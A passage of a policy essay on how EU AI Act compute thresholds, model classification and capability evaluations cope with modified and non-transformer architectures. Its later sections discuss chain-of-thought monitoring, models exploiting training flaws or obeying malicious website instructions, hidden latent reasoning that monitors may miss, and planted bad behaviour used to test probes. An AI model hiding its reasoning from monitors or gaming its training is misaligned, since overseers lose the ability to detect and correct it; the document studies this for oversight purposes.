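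Few companies are likely to reach either limit. The European Commission says in its FAQ that those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that they then need to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission.

The rule has a gap just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The counting rules include the compute used to train reused weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the law presumes a systemic risk. But the second company added only 22% of the original compute, so by the indicative criterion it isn't a provider, and the first company's model was below the threshold. The same can happen with any original model between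 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The April 2025 draft closed this gap by also making a modifier responsible if the total exceeded 10^25. Under the final text, the Commission would have to argue that the change was significant despite its small share of the compute.

### Converting a model to another architecture

Sparse upcycling turns a dense model into a mixture of experts. The developer makes several copies of each feed-forward block to serve as experts, adds a new router and continues training. The experts start out identical and diverge as the router sends them different tokens.

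A dense model with 8 billion parameters, 6 billion of them in feed-forward blocks, trained on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, by the usual approximation. Converting it to use eight copies of each feed-forward block, two of which process each token, would give it 50 billion total parameters and 14 billion active ones. If another company did the conversion, its further training would reach a third of the original compute after about 2.9 trillion tokens. It could well train for that long, since "Sparse Upcycling", the 2022 Google paper that introduced this kind of conversion, reported good results from additional training that used about half as much compute as the original pre-training. At that ratio, the company would pass the one-third threshold and become a provider, but if the original developer did the same work, the result would still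 count as its old model.

Turning a transformer into a hybrid can take far less training. A 2024 method called The Mamba in the Llama uses the similarity between attention and recurrent layers. The developer copies the matrices that produce an attention layer's keys, values and queries into a new recurrent layer. There, the key matrix controls writing to the layer's state, the value matrix supplies the content, and the query matrix controls reading from the state. The developer keeps some of the attention layers and trains the hybrid to imitate the original model. Nvidia researchers used a related approach for Jet-Nemotron in 2025. They started from a trained transformer and kept its feed-forward weights fixed while they searched for the attention layers that most needed to stay.

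If the developer of a hybrid trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, the comparison with the original run is:

- original training: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- conversion: 6 × 8 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^9 = 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP

The conversion takes about 0.13% of the original compute. Running the original model alongside the hybrid to provide answers for it to imitate adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the share to 0.18%. The developer would need 5 trillion tokens, 250 times as many as the conversion used, to reach one third of the original compute. The lowest fixed value, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 26 times the compute used.

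This is a sensible result for a successful conversion, because the aim is to preserve the model's behaviour and make it cheaper to run. But this is also a proxy failure, because the amount of compute used doesn't show whether the conversion succeeded. Someone who replaced every attention layer might end up with a model that was noticeably worse at copying from long texts, as Waleffe and colleagues found for purely recurrent models, and the one-third criterion would treat it the same way as a successful conversion.

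The documentation can also become wrong. The European Commission lists architecture as something a provider must describe to the authorities and to companies that build on the model. The original developer has to update this description if it converts the model, but if another company does the conversion with 0.13% of the compute, the only required description may still be that of a dense transformer.

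### Reused weights and distillation

A developer can also transfer abilities to a new architecture without copying any weights, by distilling an existing "parent" model into a new "student". The European Commission counts the compute used to produce reused weights but not the compute used to produce a distillation parent, so two similar hybrid models can have very different compute totals if one reuses weights and the other is distilled.

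For example, a developer might want a hybrid model the same size as its dense parent, which has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Step | Convert the parent's weights, using 100 billion tokens | Train a new network on the parent's outputs, using 4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compute carried over from the parent | 2.4 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Training the hybrid | 1.2 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
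| Running the parent to provide the outputs | 4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Total that counts | 2.4 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes | No |

The developer who distils does 40 times as much new computation, but the distilled model falls below the threshold. The two hybrids might not be equally capable, but any difference would depend on how well the distillation worked, which the computation totals don't measure.

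The two rules can also conflict. In The Mamba in the Llama, the original transformer supplies the hybrid's starting weights and is also the parent that the hybrid imitates. Its training compute is included under the rule on reused weights but excluded under the rule on parent models. The more natural reading is that it counts, because the exclusion means only that being the parent is not itself a reason to include it. So a developer who distils into an otherwise new network but copies the parent's token table may have to add the parent's entire training compute, because the new network reuses some weights.

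The European Commission gives no reason for excluding the parent's compute, but practicality probably played a part. A company that learns from a rival's model through a paid online service usually can't find out how much compute trained it. In its April 2025 draft, the Commission recognised that providers may likewise be unable to calculate the compute behind synthetic data from other companies' models, and it allowed reasonable estimates. Counting all of the parent's compute would also put very small models above the threshold. A billion-parameter model made to run on a phone could exceed 10^25 FLOP merely because its parent did.

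The main objection to excluding the parent's compute is that the parent's training contributes to the student's abilities, and the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Providers' ignorance of the parent's compute doesn't fully explain the exclusion, because the exclusion applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", and a company that distils its own model knows how much compute the parent used. The Commission could have required providers to count the parent's compute when they know it, and let providers of weak students contest the presumption. Under the current rules, the Commission can still designate a capable student as having systemic risk, but it has to notice the model first.

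When a provider distils its own model, it may be unclear whether the student is a new model. If distillation counts as later development of the parent, the student is a version of the parent and shares its classification. But training a new network on 4 trillion tokens also looks like a large pre-training run, which would make the student a new model with its own total. This second reading fits the definition better, though it gives developers an incentive to start again with a new network.

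New York first took the opposite approach to distillation. The first version of its RAISE Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and any model distilled from a frontier model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the cost condition and the distillation clause. Cooley mentions no reason for dropping distillation other than the general alignment with California's law.

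As Cooley summarises it, the original clause would have made even a weak distilled model a "frontier model". But the act's main duties applied only to large developers, which had spent over $5 million on a single frontier model and over $100 million in total. They would therefore have applied to leading companies' smaller models more often than to a start-up's copy of a leading model. Under the amended law, a distilled model counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds 10^26 operations in its own right, so New York now has no rule aimed at cheap models distilled from expensive ones.

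### Models that never stop training

The European concept of a model's lifecycle easily covers a model that keeps learning, so nobody has to decide which of thousands of updates created a new model. But the longer training continues, the less of the model can be explained by the original training run.

A provider might use 2 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and then 5 × 10^22 FLOP a day for updates. After 400 days, half of the total compute would have gone into training after release. A rival that used the same amount of compute as those updates for a new pre-training run would have to document a new model, while the first provider would only have to update its existing file. If the provider also changed the architecture gradually, the design and most of the weights' values might eventually no longer resemble the original's, but the model's lifecycle would still go back to the same pre-training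 run.

In its guidelines, the European Commission tells providers below the threshold for systemic risk to monitor their compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" so that they know if the cumulative total reaches it. This supports counting compute used to update a model after release, but doesn't settle whether it counts.

Personalised models are harder to classify. The guidelines suggest that when a customer fine-tunes a model through an online service, control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified it. A company that hosts a separately trained version for each customer could therefore have thousands of different sets of weights that legally count as one model. If customers instead ran the model on their own laptops and let it learn their habits, each would be modifying someone else's model, but with far too little compute to become a provider.

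In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model that learns during ordinary use from a chatbot that only stores notes about its user. The notes change the model's input rather than the model itself. By their definition, a design like Titans would probably count as adapting during ordinary use, because its memory parameters change as it reads.

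The AI Act has a different solution for high-risk AI systems, which are complete products that use models for purposes such as recruitment. Changes that the provider planned and included in the initial assessment don't count as a "substantial modification". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that when an agent updates its weights from deployment data, it changes in ways that the initial assessment did not evaluate. The paper argues that the provider must document whether and how the agent keeps learning.

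Pacchiardi and colleagues considered a similar approach for models, in which a provider would calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change behaviour. They knew of no way to do this and doubted one would appear soon, because the effect of training on new data generally can't be predicted before the data arrive. A provider could more realistically set limits in advance, test each update, and withdraw any that exceeded them.

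### Products that combine several models

The lifecycle also assumes that a model has a single large pre-training run. Suppose a developer trains three models separately, each with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and combines their feed-forward blocks as the experts of one network. The compute used to train all three counts toward the combined model's total, which is therefore at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold for systemic risk. The April 2025 draft gave mixture-of-experts models assembled from smaller ones as an example of this rule, and the final wording on reused weights is broad enough to include them.

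It is less clear when the combined model's lifecycle began. The combined model is a later development of each of the three originals, so a literal reading of the definition makes it the same model as each of them, even though they are different models. If combining them takes only a little further training, there is no new large pre-training run to resolve the contradiction. This definition failure could also arise with ordinary transformers whenever a developer merges separately trained models.

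The developer could instead keep the three models separate and use a small program to send each question to one of them. Each would remain below the threshold, because the presumption applies to each model, not to the product that contains them. A model that handles only a narrow set of tasks might not qualify as a general-purpose model at all. Yet users might get similar answers from this product and from the combined network. The main difference is that the network chooses experts for each token in each layer, while the program chooses once for each question.

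The Act's separate rules for AI systems may still apply to the product. Those rules depend largely on how the product is used, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that repurposing a system can move it into a higher risk tier. But the rules are a poor substitute for the duties to assess systemic risk when the product is a general assistant whose danger comes from its broad abilities.

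### Identifying a new model by its behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose comparing the behaviour of the original and altered models. They accept that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a new one, but argue that a change in behaviour is relevant for regulators. Their test could apply to a converted hybrid, a fine-tuned transformer or a model that learns during use, whoever made the change.

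Their preferred method gives each model a capability score in four cognitive domains and adds up the absolute differences:

d = Σ |C_original,i − C_altered,i|

If the original scores 4, 3, 5 and 2, and the altered model scores 4, 4, 4 and 2, the distance is 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded a chosen limit. The researchers prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. They also considered a measure of how often two models give the same answers to multiple-choice questions, corrected for the agreement expected by chance:

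κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two models that each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly would agree about 65% of the time if their answers were independent. If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. κ can show that a model now gets different questions wrong even when its overall score stays the same, but it depends heavily on the choice of questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability scores because the Act defines general-purpose models by their broad competence.

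Neither method would reliably detect a change in what a model is willing to do. After fine-tuning, a model might keep all its capability scores but become much more willing to help with a dangerous request. The researchers suggest adding measures of such tendencies but leave this for later work, which is a serious omission for safety rules.

Testing also takes more work than counting operations, and it can't be done until the altered model exists. Before a conversion, a developer can work out whether it will use more than a third of the original compute, but can't be sure how much the scores will change. The comparison also requires access to both models. The full version of the agreement measure needs the probability that each model gives to every answer, which a company using an online service may not receive. A less informative version needs only the answers.

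Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore also looked for indicators that are easier to measure, such as the compute or data used for a change. They propose experiments in which researchers apply one technique at different strengths to several models and check whether the indicator predicts the change in capability scores. The results may differ by technique. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits, can alter behaviour with almost no compute, so a one-third rule would never cover it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also note that removing skills or knowledge from a model is much easier than adding them. Their list of common alterations includes fine-tuning, distillation and pruning but not conversion to another architecture, so conversion would need separate experiments.

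They set no numerical limit, which they regard as a policy decision that needs data on how many altered models each possible limit would affect. For a model that keeps learning, the regulator would also have to choose which earlier version to compare it with. If the limit were 2 and each monthly update moved the scores by 0.3 in the same direction, no update would exceed the limit when compared with the previous month's version, but the seventh would when compared with the original.

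## How evaluations depend on architecture

An evaluator comparing a model before and after a change needs tests that work on both versions. Regulators need such tests too, so that they can correct the error when a compute threshold misclassifies a model. Researchers developed most of these tests on dense transformers, and parts of the usual procedure work less well on other architectures.

### The steps of a capability evaluation

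Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can find security flaws in software. A typical evaluation has seven steps:

1. The evaluator collects tasks, perhaps 200 programs with known flaws, and a way to check each answer.
2. The developer provides a checkpoint of the model, whose weights stay the same throughout.
3. The evaluator writes the instructions and, if the tasks require it, connects the model to tools such as a command line.
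4. The evaluator limits the effort on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens the model may generate.
5. The model attempts each task in a fresh session, so that nothing from earlier attempts can help it.
6. A program, a person or another model marks the answers. If the model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 60% of 200 tasks, that is about 3.5 percentage points.
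7. The evaluator reads some of the transcripts, including any reasoning the model wrote down, and may examine its activations, the vectors that pass between its layers.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps to explain its score. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reasoning can reveal that the model had memorised the answers, that the test software had a bug, or that the model knew it was taking a test.

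This procedure relies on six assumptions:

- the checkpoint is fixed
- the model has no memory between trials
- the number of tokens measures effort
- other evaluators can repeat the runs
- the model reasons in text that people can read
- the tools for examining its internals work on its architecture

The assumptions about readable reasoning and internal tools mainly affect the explanation of a score. The others affect the score itself.

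### Why tests of outputs mostly carry over

A test that uses only a model's answers usually works on any architecture. The software that runs such tests only needs a model that takes in text and returns text or probabilities, even if some of its layers run repeatedly. Geiping and colleagues used the same public test software on their looped model and a series of ordinary transformers. The looped model did better than the older Pythia models, about as well as the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, and worse than later OLMo models.

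Routine choices about how to score answers can affect the result more than the architecture does. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the looped model scored 38% when the scoring software accepted the right number anywhere in the answer, and 25% when it required a particular format. The weights, instructions and number of passes were the same in both cases.

Text-diffusion models are a partial exception because many multiple-choice tests are harder to score on them. These tests compare the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers, which are easy to calculate when the model produces text from left to right. A text-diffusion model fills in many positions at once, so its probabilities take more work to estimate. The evaluator can ask the model to write its answer instead, but the scores may not be comparable with older ones.

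### Models that change after the test

An evaluation describes the checkpoint tested, so its results can go out of date if the model keeps learning. The looped model's GSM8K score, for example, rose from 10% after 180 billion tokens of training to 42% after 795 billion. But this was pre-training on a mixture rich in code and mathematics, and a model may learn far less from ordinary use. When Di Nepi and colleagues let only the memory of their small Titans model learn from new articles, the model's scores barely changed.

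A developer can keep a copy of the tested version, run a short set of the same tests on each update, and go back to the copy if the results are unacceptable. Korbak and colleagues similarly suggest that a developer might prefer an earlier checkpoint if the model's reasoning becomes less readable during training.

Evaluation is harder when each customer's copy of a model learns separately, because the evaluator then has to test a sample of the copies. If 5% of the copies had acquired a dangerous ability, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them. But some customers would object to outsiders testing copies that had learned from their private documents.

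### Memory between trials

With an ordinary transformer, a fresh session is normally enough to separate one trial from the next, because the stored keys and values belong to a single conversation. Recurrent and hybrid models need more care. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) studied Qwen3.5, a family of hybrid models whose recurrent layers overwrite their state in place. The experiments compared several changes to the same passage, and each change started from its own copy of the state so that earlier changes would not affect later ones.

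The same mistake in a capability test could let a model use hints from one task in another, or let a confusing task distort the results of later tasks. Evaluators can prevent this by saving the starting state and restoring it before every trial.

Tests that start with an empty memory may also understate what a model can do for customers who let its memory build up over weeks. For such a model, the evaluator should add a second series of trials in which the memory persists, and repeat the series with the tasks in different orders, since the result of the fiftieth task may depend on the previous 49. A company that supplies a saved state with a model should have the two tested together, because the weights alone no longer determine what the model can do.

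### Measuring effort

A token limit restricts how much computation a dense transformer can use, because each token takes roughly the same amount, apart from attention, which takes more as the text gets longer. The limit doesn't make different models strictly comparable, since a larger model uses more computation per token. In a looped model, the amount of computation also depends on the number of passes.

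For the looped model of Geiping and colleagues, the operations per token with r passes through the core are about

2 × (1.5 + 1.5r + 0.5) billion = (4 + 3r) billion

This gives 16 billion operations per token for 4 passes and 196 billion for 64, about 12 times as many. Without the 0.5 billion parameters of the token table, the ratio is 97.5/7.5, or 13. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes 1.6 × 10^13 operations with 4 passes and about 2 × 10^14 with 64, although the token budget is the same.

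The model solved none of the GSM8K problems with a single pass and up to 42% with 32 passes. An evaluator could have obtained either score with the same weights and token limit, so a report that gave only those two details would omit the cause of the difference.

The number of passes the model needs depends on the test and the prompt. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, the model came close to its best score with eight passes. On the harder ARC questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes when the prompt contained no worked examples, after about 20 when it contained one, and after 32 when it contained 25 to 50. An evaluator who chose the number of passes using an easy test could therefore underestimate the model on a harder one.

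The operator can also let the model stop early. Geiping and colleagues stopped the passes for each token once another pass hardly changed the prediction. The model then used about 3.5 more passes per token on questions about moral scenarios than on school mathematics, and its score in a test of conversation barely fell, from 5.63 to 5.56. Under such a rule, the number of passes varies from token to token, so the evaluator can't report it as a single setting.

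Written reasoning leaves a record of its length. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) notes that longer written reasoning takes up more of a model's context, while running layers repeatedly adds computation without taking up any. Someone with access only to the public interface could time the answers to estimate how much computation the model used, but a busy server also makes answers slower.

The best remedy is to report a curve instead of a single score. Geiping and colleagues plot their results against the number of passes. Evaluators could plot theirs against operations per task, which would also allow comparisons between architectures. For dangerous capabilities, the curve should extend at least to the highest setting users can choose. The same method works for the number of steps in a text-diffusion model.

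### Repeatable runs

Two runs of a language model can differ because the software usually picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. An evaluator can remove most of this variation by always taking the most probable token. The looped model still has another source of randomness, because its core starts from a random state.

Geiping and colleagues designed the core so that repeated passes should lead to the same final state from any starting point. The random start is therefore a reason to check whether results are repeatable, but it doesn't show that they vary much. Results are most likely to vary when the operator allows too few passes for the state to settle. In one example the researchers examined, the state settled most slowly on the key words of the question.

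Some mixture-of-experts models limit how many tokens each expert can take from a batch, and send the rest to another expert or past the layer altogether. If the batch contains requests from several customers, the model's answer to one of them can vary with what the others asked.

Evaluators can record the random seed, the software version and the batch settings, repeat each task several times, and report the spread of the results. They most need to be able to reproduce a run when a model does something dangerous, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the developer has fixed the problem.

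### Why transformers reason in readable text

A reasoning model writes out its steps in text called a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues, about 40 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and research institutes, argue that this text gives evaluators an unusual opportunity to detect misbehavior. Models that exploited a flaw in their training or followed malicious instructions on a website have often said so in their reasoning.

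In a transformer, information flows from earlier layers to later ones, and from earlier tokens to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. A model with L layers can therefore carry out a chain of about L dependent steps without written reasoning, and up to L × T steps if it writes T tokens of reasoning. For a model with 100 layers, writing 1,000 tokens raises the limit from about 100 steps to 100,000.

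Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers need written reasoning for sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can normally understand this reasoning because models learn to use words as people do. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but this tendency is less dependable.

Korbak and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may leave out important steps, and that some harmful actions may require little reasoning at all. A monitor that finds nothing wrong is therefore not strong evidence that a model is safe. They also warn that new architectures, such as looped models and models that reason in hidden vectors, could remove the need for models to write anything down.

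### Evidence on hidden reasoning

Coconut, a method from Meta, is the best-known example of reasoning in hidden vectors. It skips the step that turns the last layer's output into a word and uses the output vector directly as the next input (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). Information can then pass from the last layer back to the first without being converted to text.

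Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on worked solutions and gradually replaced the written steps with vectors. On logic puzzles that required planning, the model got more answers right as it used more vectors. It did better than a version that wrote out its reasoning, and generated far fewer tokens. They think a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, so the model doesn't have to commit to one too early.

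Later results are more mixed. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of them used successors to Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT. CODI trains a model to reach the same answers through hidden vectors as through written steps. SIM-CoT adds a decoder that learns to turn each vector back into the corresponding step.

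| How the model reasons | Mathematics problems solved | Common-sense questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 26% | 68% |
| Writes out its steps | 62% | 63% |
| Hidden vectors (CODI) | 56% | 66% |
| Hidden vectors (SIM-CoT) | 56% | 64% |

In mathematics, hidden reasoning produced most of the gain that written reasoning did. On the common-sense questions, the model did best when it answered immediately, so the argument that it has to think aloud does not apply there.

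Ferreira and colleagues then tested how well a monitor could detect a model relying on a remark added to the question, such as a user's guess at the answer. They trained the models further so that they often followed these remarks. A model counted as relying on the remark if it gave the suggested answer only when the remark was there. The monitor had to recognise this from a single run.

The most consistent monitor was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input while the model produces its answer. It worked about as well for hidden reasoning as for written reasoning. In mathematics, a monitor that read the written steps could match the probe, because the steps often led to a different number from the one the model gave. The written steps were less useful for common-sense questions, where many explanations fit the same answer. Turning hidden vectors back into text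 helped a specially trained monitor in mathematics but not on the common-sense questions.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was visible. This is encouraging for evaluators who have that access, but the experiment used small models and one simple behaviour. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, which evaluators may not have for rare or dangerous behaviours.

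Evaluators also need to interpret text recovered from hidden vectors cautiously. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compared hidden-reasoning models with similar models that had no recurrence. Patterns that earlier researchers had taken for signs of step-by-step reasoning appeared in both, and even in untrained models. Recovered text that seems plausible is therefore weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. A better test is to alter the hidden vectors and see whether the answer changes.

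### What OpenAI said about readable reasoning in 2026

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) describes tests in which leading models had little ability to control what they wrote in their reasoning. That makes their written reasoning more trustworthy as evidence, as long as the models still need to write it out.

In September, a dispute over OpenAI's Astra model raised the question of whether that need would last. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the news site The Information, relying on one anonymous source, had said Astra used recurrent depth, the technique behind looped models. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

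Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and OpenAI gave no further details when Hashim asked.

If Astra has at most about twice as many layers as GPT-4, that is fairly strong evidence that it still has to write down long chains of reasoning. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could then take at most about 200 dependent steps per token, far fewer than the 100,000 that GPT-4 could take by writing 1,000 tokens. But a deeper model can do more between written steps, so a monitor may see fewer of the intermediate results. A newer model may also do more in each layer, which a comparison of depth would miss. Outsiders can't check how many layers either model has without access to its design.

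Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to measure and report how well others can monitor their models' reasoning. Pachocki had also warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Pachocki's essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), which appeared a few days after the dispute began, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

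### How to measure whether reasoning is still readable

Korbak and colleagues propose several measurements that could settle such disputes. Evaluators could test how well a model solves hard problems without writing out its reasoning. If it scores almost as well as it does with written reasoning, it no longer needs the text for those problems. In the table above, the gap in mathematics was 36 points for the ordinary model and would have been 6 for the two models with hidden vectors. Evaluators could also alter the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or measure directly how often a monitor catches known misbehaviour.

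*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that require fewer resources. A language model rates the reasoning's legibility (how easily a person could follow it) and coverage (how much of the reasoning needed for the answer it contains). These ratings are useful for tracking changes between versions. A high rating shows that the text would be enough to reach the answer, but it doesn't rule out other reasoning inside the model.

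Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such results and to consider them before adopting a new architecture. They also want any developer that chooses a design whose reasoning people can't read to explain the decision in the model's published documentation. They do not call for an absolute ban on these designs, because another design or training method might improve safety enough to outweigh a small loss of readability.

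### Interpretability tools for recurrent models

If evaluators can't rely on written reasoning, they depend more on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Most interpretability tools come from work on transformers, but many act on the vector that each layer adds to and passes on. Modern recurrent models also have such a vector.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried three tools on the recurrent models Mamba and RWKV:

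- **Steering** adds a vector to the activations to make a behaviour more or less likely. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, it changed the probability of the most responsive behaviour by up to 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer. It had little effect on some other behaviours in either model.
- **The tuned lens** translates the activations of each layer into a prediction of the next word. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer.
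- **Probes** looked for correct answers inside models that the researchers had trained to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared. The probes had learned only from prompts with "Alice", but they could still identify the right answers in most cases.

The two kinds of model also seem to represent language in similar ways. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features that each tend to respond to one thing, such as a word ending or a topic. It matched each feature in a transformer with the most similar one in Mamba. The average correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.76 between two transformers that differed only in their random starting point. Two autoencoders trained on the same transformer reached only 0.81, so changing the architecture added little to the ordinary variation.

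Comparing individual neurons showed almost no similarity, so the result depends on choosing a suitable tool. The models also differed slightly in how they work. Mamba often stores information about a token when it processes the next one, so a researcher who looked only where a transformer would store it could miss it. Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, likewise found no systematic difference in features, and calls the evidence preliminary. The models in both studies had at most 160 million parameters, far fewer than any model the laws are concerned with.

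Tools for the recurrent state itself are less mature. In the models that Young studied, each token adds a matrix to the state. A standard autoencoder works with vectors and can't replace that matrix, so Young built one that learns matrices of the right form. In a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters, replacing the model's own matrix with a learned one changed the output less than deleting the matrix did in 92.4% of 4,851 cases. The figure for a small Mamba-2 model was 88.1%.

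The same method did no better than chance in a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start also produced matrices of which fewer than 1% closely matched those from the first run. An evaluator could not yet rely on this tool to examine the state of a large hybrid model.

### Interpretability tools for mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models may be easier to examine than dense ones, because neurons in a dense model typically respond to many unrelated things. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested how well single neurons in 12 models could identify each of 58 concepts. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models did consistently better than those in dense models. The advantage was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token (about 6% in one model, compared with 25% in another).

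*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) also found that features overlapped less in mixture-of-experts models than in dense models with the same number of active or total parameters. Herbst and colleagues may have somewhat overestimated the advantage they measured, though, because they compared the best result from any layer and any expert. A model with many experts has more chances to contain an unusually good neuron.

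It is less clear what a whole expert does. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found in *RouterInterp* that each expert handled a collection of largely unrelated things. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the features fell into 11.3 groups on average. A single speciality would have given one group, and a random selection of features about 16.6.

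This result suggests that examining a single expert would not reliably show what a model knows about biology, and that removing the expert would not reliably remove that knowledge, because the knowledge is spread across experts that also do other things.

Lasy and colleagues used the features to write plain-language descriptions of each expert, and asked another model to predict from these descriptions when the router would choose that expert. The descriptions scored 0.49 on a scale up to 1, well above the 0.30 for descriptions based on the tokens an expert usually receives, but they still left much of the routing unexplained.

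Before relying on any of these tools with a new architecture, evaluators should test them on a case where the answer is known. The experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" suggests a way to do this. The developer trains a copy of the model to behave badly under a particular condition, and the evaluator checks whether the tool detects that behaviour. A tool that fails this test isn't ready for use, though one that passes may still miss bad behaviour that nobody planted on purpose.

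### What access evaluators need

Each of these checks requires a certain level of access, and the ordinary public interface is enough for only a few of them.

| What the evaluator wants to find out | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How many tasks the model can solve | Ordinary interface |
| Whether customers use the version that the evaluator tested | Records of versions, or a way to compare the weights on the servers |
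| What the model can do with an empty or a full memory | Ability to save, clear and restore its state |
| How much computation an answer took | Settings for passes or steps, and usage records |
| Whether a run gives the same result again | Random seed, software version and batch settings |
| What the model wrote while reasoning | Full reasoning text, not a summary |
| What the hidden vectors contain | Weights, code and activations during a run |

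An evaluator who gets the weights of an unusual model also needs its code and configuration. But a developer could provide most of the information in the table through a special interface, without handing over the weights.

The EU has given its regulator broad powers to obtain such access. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge compliance if the provider's documents are not sufficient (European Commission, *Article 92*). It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Providers who refuse to comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

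The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires each request to specify the access required and a deadline. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include the model's interface, source code and weights, and the infrastructure that runs it. Evaluators may also ask to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model".

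On a natural reading, that last phrase covers the running state of a recurrent model, a memory like that of Titans, and the hidden vectors of a looped model, none of which fits easily into the definitions of model weights. Access to the infrastructure should let an evaluator see how many passes the operator allows. The European Commission can also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matters for tests that need thousands of long runs. It can tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

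The access may be as extensive as that of the provider's own employees. PPC Land (2026) reports that the business association AI & Partners objected to this clause in the March draft because it makes the standard depend on the provider. The final regulation keeps the clause but requires the access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. The Commission can also appoint independent experts, after checking their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. It will probably need them for unusual architectures, since the responsible unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan.

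## Reporting duties and company safety policies

The AI Office can demand access to a model's weights, code and running state, but it first has to know that the model exists and deserves attention. Regulators mostly learn this from developers' own reports. Each reporting rule specifies which event obliges a developer to report and what the report must contain, and a new architecture can cause problems with both.

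### Events that oblige a developer to report

Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute.

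With a looped model, a design decision can start the two-week notification period. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 7 × 10^24 FLOP with 16 passes per token, then switches to 32 passes halfway through. If nearly all the arithmetic is in the repeated layers, the first half uses 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and the second half uses about 7 × 10^24, for a total of about 1.05 × 10^25. The developer then has to notify, even though the number of parameters and the amount of data haven't changed.

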